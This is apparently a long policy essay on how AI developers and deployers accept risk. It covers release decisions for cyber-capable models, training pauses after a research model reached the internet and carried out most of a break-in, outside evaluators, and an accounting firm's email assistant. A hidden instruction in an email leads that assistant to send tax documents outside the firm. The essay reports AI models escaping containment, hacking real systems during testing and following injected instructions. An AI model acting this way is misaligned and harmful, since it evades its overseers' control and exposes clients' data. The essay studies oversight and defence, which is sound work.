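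The new specialist model scored 48.5 per cent on ExploitGym. Android Central gives a score of 42.4 per cent for Astra, the model on general sale, so the specialist is only moderately better at this task if OpenAI ran both tests the same way. The two models probably differ more in which requests they answer. *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports that the previous specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, answered 95 per cent of sensitive security requests in an OpenAI test, while the ordinary Sol answered 1.5 per cent with its safeguards on.

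With most refusals removed, the main safeguard is control over who can use the model. OpenAI's vetting for such access includes identity checks, monitoring and binding agreements. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI began with a small number of approved customers because misuse of the model could make cyberattacks much more powerful. The remaining risks are that an approved customer misuses the model or a criminal takes over an approved account. OpenAI had listed both in its threat model for Astra.

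The size of this risk depends on the number of customers. Suppose each has a 0.5 per cent chance per year of losing control of its account, independently of the others. With 20 customers, the chance of at least one loss is

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 10 per cent

With 500 customers it is about 92 per cent. OpenAI plans to extend access from its first group to all customers of Daybreak Red, the programme for its most permissive models. Each extension is a new risk decision, even if the model is unchanged, and requires evidence of how quickly OpenAI notices a stolen account, which a test of the model's skill can't provide.

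Wider access also has benefits, since customers can search their own private software for flaws. But the Firefox flaws are a weaker argument for wider access than they seem, because a developer can run a model itself and report what it finds without giving anyone else access.

### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic faced a problem like the Astra one earlier, in May 2025, but it concerned biological weapons instead of hacking. In one trial, volunteers wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who used Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as those with only the internet. The trial was small, and writing a good plan is much easier than acquiring a weapon.

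Anthropic's threshold for stricter protection was a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The company hadn't determined that Claude Opus 4 crossed this threshold, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. As a precaution, it applied its AI Safety Level 3 standard, which added classifiers to block help with these weapons and tighter security to make the model harder to steal. Anthropic released the model to the public with these protections, while acknowledging that someone might still find a jailbreak. The security standard did not aim to stop the most capable state hackers.

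This precaution was less disruptive than withholding the model. Customers with no interest in pathogens would hardly have noticed it, and Anthropic got to practise with the stricter safeguards before it was sure it needed them. The later classifiers refuse far fewer harmless requests, which suggests that the practice was useful.

In April 2026, Anthropic made a costlier decision when it kept Claude Mythos Preview off general sale. It based the decision on the model's skill at finding and exploiting flaws in real software, which the ExploitBench and cyber range results support. It gave access to selected technology companies and maintainers of important software so they could fix flaws before others found them. Anthropic said its written safety policy had not required this, so the threshold was a judgement made for this case. A company can make a good decision that way, but outsiders can't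 predict what it will do next time.

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as its best-aligned model so far, but also as probably the one that posed the most risk from misalignment, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Astra's record supports this reasoning.

Anthropic had once agreed to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities, but it softened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). This gave the company more freedom to decide case by case shortly before it restricted Mythos Preview. The restriction shows that Anthropic would still limit a model when no rule forced it to, but not that it would stop building one.

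The restriction bought defenders some time. Five months later OpenAI put Astra, which was better at writing exploits, on general sale behind filters.

### Two models withdrawn by the government

In June 2026, the US government temporarily took over a release decision from a company. The Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, 2026).

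The dates and the legal power are clear, but they don't show which finding led to the order or what level of risk the department considered too high. The return also has several possible explanations. Anthropic may have repaired a flaw, which would have reduced the risk. The government may have reassessed the risk and decided it had always been small. Or the two sides may have agreed on conditions, such as limits on who could use the models, in which case the remaining risk would depend on how well those conditions work. A customer deciding on 2 July whether to resume using the models would need to know which explanation was true.

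Secrecy is sometimes justified when a flaw hasn't been fixed. Once the models were back, the government could have at least published what kind of harm it feared and what kind of change satisfied it. But in November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on its wider framework for testing AI models. OpenAI's "sufficiently" is vague, but the system card at least gives critics claims they can dispute.

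### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI also decided several times in 2026 not to accept a risk, at least for a time. The first decision concerned a model trained for long tasks, which a limited group of employees was using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model failed in new ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from those failures.

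The Hugging Face break-in led to a much broader stop. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately paused research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with a path to the internet. It examined each type of work separately before letting that work resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on the latest models it meant to release.

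The limits that OpenAI put on internal work with Astra in August also caused some of the delay. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing development at the Critical level, and calls this the first time safety concerns had led the company to pause parts of its AI development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads were still stopped on 18 August.

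OpenAI set three kinds of condition for resuming. Two were the isolation and monitoring rules that followed the break-in, and the third applied to the largest run. They differ in how easily anyone could check them:

- A red team can test the isolation directly, by taking over one service and trying to reach the internet from it.
- An auditor can count the runs that have no monitoring. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it watches over, so there is a standing temptation to leave some runs out.
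- For its largest planned run, OpenAI also wanted more evidence of alignment from smaller training runs. It did not publish how much would be enough.

The largest run restarted on 28 August, ten days after OpenAI announced the hold. OpenAI says the new safety and security requirements were in place by then. It published test results for Astra within a week, but not the results from the smaller runs that were meant to justify the restart. Some experimental runs remained on hold.

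Less than a month later, OpenAI paused again after a research model gained limited internet access. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The requirements met in August had evidently not closed every route to the internet. In its November account of its risk management, OpenAI reports that it has since followed a simpler rule of running frontier training without live internet access. An outsider could verify that more easily than a claim that the remaining connections are safe. The company also built a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

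Anthropic argued that it didn't need a pause like the one in August because its guardrails prevent the behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That argument is weakened by the company's disclosure that summer that its own models had hacked real systems during testing.

### The decisions side by side

| Decision | Main public evidence | Threshold | What the decision relied on | Risk disclosed |
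|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra: general release with restricted cyber functions | Unknown flaws found and exploited; 91.5% of jailbreak prompts refused | Critical, met | Refusals, classifiers, monitoring | Weaker monitoring of reasoning; some jailbreaks likely |
| GPT-6 Cyber: vetted customers only | 948 Linux exploits; 81 Firefox flaws | Critical, met | Vetting and monitoring | Harm if it reaches the wrong hands |
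| Claude Opus 4: general release | Small trial of weapons planning | Level 3, not ruled out | Classifiers, protection against theft | Jailbreaks; theft by the most capable states |
| Claude Mythos Preview: selected partners only | Exploits for flaws in real software | None that required the restriction | Choice of partners | More harm if it misbehaves |
| Two Anthropic models: withdrawn, then restored | Little beyond the dates and the legal power | Not public | Export controls | Not public |
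| OpenAI's training: paused, then resumed | The Hugging Face break-in; Astra's test results | Critical, not ruled out; new security rules | Isolation, monitoring, alignment tests | Containment could fail, as it did in September |

Astra and GPT-6 Cyber had the same Critical rating, but Astra got a general release and GPT-6 Cyber went to a short list of customers, so the rating did not determine who got access. Access depended more on whether OpenAI could remove the dangerous function from the version it sold. Most Astra customers don't need exploits, so OpenAI could remove that function, but GPT-6 Cyber would have had little purpose without it.

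Developers also gave much more detail about their models' dangerous capabilities than about their safeguards. Readers can find out how many hours Astra took to break a browser, but not how many hours a person needs to break Astra's safeguards. This is partly because a capability test ends in a clear success, while a safeguard test ends when the testers run out of time. Another reason is that a high capability score helps sell the model.

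### Releases that nobody hears about

These accounts come from companies that released something or wanted credit for delaying a release. A developer that quietly drops a model because its safeguards failed has no system card to publish. Suppose one company reviews 20 models in a year and refuses five, and another approves all 20. The first would publish 15 favourable decisions and the second 20, but the documents would not show which company had the stricter review. The EU Code may not help much, because developers normally submit the main report to the AI Office when they put a model on the market.

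The opposite mistake is to treat a visible delay as proof of strictness. OpenAI's pauses were real and expensive, but a company that had isolated its tests properly from the start might not have needed to pause. Axios notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work and that neither was stopping.

A company's account also can't show what would have happened if it had decided differently. If no major attack using Astra is reported in its first year, the filters may have worked, criminals may have preferred a model they could run on their own machines, or an attack may have gone unnoticed. Restricting Mythos Preview may have prevented break-ins, but it may also have left flaws unfixed in the software of small organisations that weren't invited.

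Developers could narrow these gaps without publishing jailbreaks. They could report each year how many models and products were submitted for review and how many were approved, changed, delayed or refused, so that outsiders could see whether the review is strict. They could also follow up a sample of the accounts they ban and report how many had links to real intrusions, to learn what the filters achieve. When they restart paused work, they could publish the condition they had set beforehand and the result that met it. For the run that OpenAI restarted on 28 August, that would mean publishing the alignment results from the smaller training runs and the score OpenAI had required of them.

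## Who signs, who checks and who answers for harm

Even a good test is little use if the person who wants the launch also chooses the test, interprets the result and signs off on the risk. If OpenAI published the alignment score it had required before restarting its largest training run, outsiders would want to know who had set that score and whether anyone could have refused the restart. The accounting firm's clients could ask similar questions about the email assistant.

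### Four roles

The owner of a system builds or runs it, and usually wants it to launch. A tester looks for weaknesses. Someone with authority accepts the remaining risk, and a person or body uninvolved in that decision reviews it.

| Role | US federal agency | Firm with three lines of defence | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns the system | System owner | Business unit (first line) | Research and product teams |
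| Tests it | Assessor | Security staff or outside testers | Company evaluators and outside assessors |
| Accepts the risk | Authorising official | Senior manager in the first line | Chief executive or a designee |
| Reviews the decision | Inspector general | Internal audit (third line) | Board committee |

Under NIST's process, an authorising official can't be a contractor. The official can have a representative prepare the authorisation package and negotiate with the system owner, but can't delegate the signature. The chief AI officer can separately waive practices the White House requires for high-impact AI. An inspector general, who reports to Congress as well as to the head of the agency, can investigate either decision.

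Banks and other large companies often divide the work into three lines of defence. The first line is the business unit that runs the system and owns its risk. The second is the risk, security and compliance staff, who set rules and challenge the first line. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs. It reports to the board, so a manager in the first line can't easily suppress its findings.

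At the accounting firm, the partner responsible for client work is in the first line and can accept a risk within limits that all the partners have agreed on. The head of security, in the second line, can object. A small firm probably has no internal auditors, but it could ask a partner from another office to review the decision.

Three lines of defence protect less than they seem to if all three rely on the same evidence. If the head of security can't test a language model and the auditor only checks that a test report exists, everyone depends on the supplier's figures. The second line therefore needs enough money to commission its own test.

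### How the frontier developers decide

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends a decision. The group first reads one report on what a model can do and another on its safeguards, then assesses the residual risk. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision, "including accepting any residual risks". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

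Leadership appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms and can decide without the group. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, urges OpenAI in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) to remove leadership's power to override the group. This would give the group a veto and make it harder to sacrifice safety to meet a launch date, but leadership could decline to reappoint anyone who used it. Having the board committee appoint the group for longer terms would probably do more for its independence than a veto.

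A federal authorising official can overrule an assessor, but the assessor's findings stay in the file. OpenAI's framework similarly requires the company to record its advisory group's decisions and reasons, and lets employees ask for a summary. OpenAI could help outsiders judge the arrangement by publishing how often leadership has departed from the group's advice.

The organisation around the group has been changing. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework refers readers to the 2025 document for decision roles and lists the Head of Preparedness among those who may propose changes. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary of press reports, states that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August and gave its duties to other groups. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber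 Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was rewriting its safety rules the same month. Duties can survive a reorganisation only if each one has a new named owner.

Until its February 2026 revision, Anthropic's policy required the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer to make the decision jointly and share it with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The trustees hold no financial stake in Anthropic and can elect directors, which makes them more independent than an advisory group appointed by management. However, being told about a decision gives the board and trustees little power unless they have time to stop it.

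Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework calls for a safety case review before an external launch once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels. The Future of Life Institute asked the company to establish clear decision-making authority, appoint an executive risk officer and arrange an independent audit. Unless outsiders know who decides, they can't tell whether that person was independent of the team that wanted the launch.

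### Developer, deployer and the contract between them

The EU AI Act divides duties among the companies in the supply chain. The developer of a general-purpose model must give companies that build on it documentation of what the model can and can't do. A company that builds a finished system and puts it into use under its own name is that system's provider, even if only its own staff use it. If the accountants opened an office in Dublin, they would be the deployer of a finished assistant they bought for it, and both provider and deployer of one they built.

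A company that heavily retrains a model can also become responsible for the modified model. As a guide, the Commission sets the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original.

The Act places more duties on deployers of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. An assistant that only drafts emails is unlikely to be high-risk, but data protection law still applies to it. That law normally makes the firm responsible for its clients' personal data, whoever built the assistant, so the clients and the regulator will go to the firm first if tax returns leak.

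The firm may then seek compensation from its supplier, but suppliers' standard terms commonly cap their liability at about a year's fees. If 50 employees use the assistant at £25 a month each, the cap is £15,000. If a leak costs the firm £400,000, it would have to pay at least £385,000 itself, unless insurance covers the loss.

OpenAI wants governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems they each control. This works well for the accountants' mail server but less well for EchoLeak, where customers owned the data and only Microsoft could repair the flaw.

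A deployer that can't inspect a model can still test the installed product and limit what that product can reach. In the contract, the accountants could also ask for 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model or its default settings, prompt notice of security incidents, and permission for their red team to attack the service. A small firm may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. It then has to base its decision on the controls it runs itself, or do without the function.

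### Risks that fall on outsiders

NIST describes the risk owner as the person who owns the loss, but the partner who signs for the email assistant doesn't bear all of it. Suppose a leak exposes 2,000 clients, who each lose an average of £300 in money and time. That adds £600,000 to the firm's own loss of £400,000. If the chance of a leak is 5 per cent a year, the expected annual loss is £20,000 for the firm alone and £50,000 for the firm and its clients together. A control that costs £30,000 a year and prevents nearly all leaks would therefore cost more than it saves the firm, but less than it saves the firm and its clients combined.

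The firm should use the larger figure, since the clients didn't choose the assistant. It should also tell clients about the assistant and let them deny it access to their documents. Disclosing this only in terms of business that no client reads would give them little choice.

Frontier developers can't ask the people at risk for consent because nobody knows who the victims of a future cyber attack would be. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Under the same framework, one executive can accept the residual risk on behalf of everyone who might be harmed.

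It also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the adjustment publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

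Chemical plants and airlines, like AI developers, expose people to risks they never agreed to, but public authorities set limits on those industries. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that frontier laboratories "largely set their own rules" for frontier risks and calls for mandatory national requirements. An elected government has a better claim than a chief executive to accept a risk for the public, but the secrecy around the government's intervention in Anthropic's releases shows that it can also decide without explaining its reasons.

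Compensation can't make up for the largest harms, because few companies could pay for hundreds of billions of dollars of damage and no payment can undo a death. A limit set before release therefore matters more for a frontier model than for the email assistant, whose owner could reimburse most clients.

### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Outside evaluators can check a developer's claims without being on its payroll, but they depend on it for access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced a programme with four organisations, which *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

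Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's alignment tests, with access to a few models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI approves each staff member, decides on requests for more access, and can ask Transluce to redact non-public information. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

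Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because an internal research model did most of the Hugging Face break-in. The board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the power to overrule management, will still receive the complete findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI. A team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

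NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers consider OpenAI's programme much narrower than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it without prior approval. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

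A clean report is more reassuring when the evaluators had wide access. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a developer's tests have missed a serious problem. If evaluators with wide access would find and publish such a problem nine times out of ten, a clean report lowers that chance to about 4 per cent. If narrow access and redactions reduce this to four times out of ten, a clean report lowers it only to about 20 per cent. This difference helps explain why critics care about interviews and internal messages.

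Even limited access has been useful. METR found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring in 2026, and OpenAI then widened the monitoring's coverage. In its new assessment of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, METR has more freedom than an ordinary contractor because it sets its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire's role is closer to consultancy, with findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work.

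Timing is another possible source of pressure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before findings are published. A delay makes sense for a flaw a criminal could exploit, but it needs a deadline, because otherwise the flaws that take longest to fix would also stay secret the longest.

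### Proposals for registered auditors

California's legislature has passed two bills that would make evaluators more like financial auditors. SB 813 would create a process for designating independent organisations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence, transparency and accountability. Lehane endorsed both bills on 9 September, when they were on their way to the governor. OpenAI would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally, with common rules on qualifications and access to sensitive information.

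Registration would help a deployer tell a competent auditor from a firm that runs one benchmark and issues a certificate. But it would not remove the main conflict of interest if developers still choose and pay their auditors. Arthur Andersen was licensed when it approved the accounts of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, and it also earned large consulting fees from the company. The US Congress responded by creating a public board to inspect auditors and restricting the other services they could sell to companies they audit.

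AI auditing could copy those rules. A regulator could also assign auditors from an approved list and charge developers a common fee, which would make it harder to shop for a lenient auditor. Expertise would still be scarce, and some experts move between evaluators and developers. Mikita Balesni, for example, was a founding member of Apollo before joining OpenAI, and Jasmine Wang led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but an evaluator who hopes for a job at a developer may hesitate to embarrass it. OpenAI's November programme includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

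### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) dates the first press report to 1 October and the researchers' public letter to 8 October. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine it.

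CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes OpenAI's statement that "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. The company has not published details, and it denies that the dismissals were about safety or speaking out.

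The researchers describe the reasons differently. Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Wang says the company's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her that access for recruiting and that she asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

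The public evidence doesn't settle the dispute. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't describe without exposing the same confidential information. It may also have enforced its rules more strictly against people whose work was inconvenient. Both could be true, since an employee can break a real rule that managers usually overlook.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Korbak and colleagues wrote that if conduct considered normal one month becomes grounds for dismissal the next, everyone has to guess what is allowed. An engineer who isn't sure whether talking to METR is safe may say less, even if OpenAI never intended that. The company's framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations, but people will do so only if they trust the procedure.

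The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI has not ended its work with METR, which joined the November programme. Access in that programme is narrower than Altman promised in September, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals caused this.

Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Researchers addressed a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. The committee could have an outside lawyer review the investigation and publish a conclusion without the confidential details. OpenAI could also give staff a short written list of what they may tell an approved evaluator.

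### When warnings become routine

People who feel free to speak can still stop noticing a problem. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance* in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals in the booster rockets were meant to keep hot gas away from the joints, and the design allowed for no damage to the seals. Engineers saw damage on the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They analysed it, concluded that there was enough safety margin and accepted it. Similar damage on later flights then seemed normal.

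The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at the booster manufacturer argued against flying in such cold weather. Managers overruled them, partly because the engineers couldn't prove the seals would fail. Vaughan found that people had mostly followed the rules. Each decision was only slightly riskier than the one before, and nobody compared the latest with the original design.

Past success made the risk look smaller than it was. The shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew, but even with a 4 per cent chance of disaster per flight, 24 safe flights in a row would happen about 38 per cent of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). At 95 per cent confidence, the record ruled out only a risk above about 12 per cent per flight.

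The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025. He warned that companies come to trust unreliable model output because nothing has gone wrong so far, and then drop the human checks. This seems a realistic danger for the accountants. If hidden instructions altered five of the assistant's drafts in a month and employees caught all five, the partners might conclude that the approval step works. But even employees who missed 20 per cent of bad drafts would catch five in a row about a third of the time. The five drafts would also show that attacks regularly get past the filter.

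OpenAI's warnings before the Hugging Face break-in only partly fit the pattern Vaughan describes. The engineers she studied discussed the seals openly for years, whereas OpenAI's warnings came within weeks and staff communicated them poorly. The decision to resume testing on 7 July fits the pattern better, because the responders treated a breach of the isolation as a fault to repair, not as evidence against the assumption that isolation would hold.

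A written limit makes this kind of drift easier to see if people compare each new event with the original limit and not with last month's. An acceptance should also expire. If renewal takes only a signature, the partner will probably renew it, so the firm should require new evidence for renewal and end the assistant's access by default when the acceptance expires.

### The acceptance record for the email assistant

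In this invented record, the partner has chosen tighter permissions than the red team tested in November. The assistant can now see only recent mail, which reduces the estimated cost of a leak from £1 million to £100,000, including £60,000 of harm to clients. The partner judged the chance of a leak to be 1 per cent a year after discussing the tests with the red team and the firm's insurer.

| Item | Entry |
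|---|---|
| Finding | On 12 October 2026, a hidden instruction in a stranger's email made the assistant send tax documents to an outside address. |
| System covered | Summaries and draft replies for 50 staff, on a named model version with thinking on. |
| Evidence | 2–13 November: two testers tried 30 hostile emails ten times each, with no leaks; up to about one in ten similar attacks could still work. 20 November: a script with the assistant's credentials failed to get a file out by email, shared folder, calendar invitation, web request or remote image. 24 November: staff approved three of 30 planted errors. |
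| Why there is no repair | The model can't reliably separate instructions from data. |
| Controls | The mail server lets the assistant send only within the firm. An employee checks the recipient and attachment before sending anything outside. The assistant can search only the last 30 days of mail. Remote images are off. The firm keeps full logs and has practised cancelling the assistant's credentials. |
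| Residual risk | An employee may send a draft that an attacker has altered, or an attacker may find an untested route. Estimated chance: 1% a year, with a plausible range of 0.2% to 3%. Expected loss: £1,000 a year, with a range of £200 to £3,000. |
| Who bears it | The firm and about 200 clients with documents in recent mail. The firm wrote to all clients on 16 November and offered to exclude their documents. |
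| Objection | The lead tester wanted to block mail from unknown senders until spring. The partner disagreed because new clients' enquiries are one of the assistant's main uses. |
| Accepted by | Helen Marsh, partner responsible for client work, 30 November 2026. |
| Reviewed by | David Okoro, a partner in another office who took no part in the project, 2 December 2026. |
| Expiry | 26 February 2027. The assistant loses access to client mail that evening unless Marsh signs a new record based on new tests. |
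| Triggers for earlier review | A client document reaches an unapproved address; the supplier changes the model or its defaults; the assistant gets a new tool or data source; someone publishes an attack on a similar product; staff approve six of 30 planted errors; or attackers alter three drafts in a month, even if staff catch them all. |
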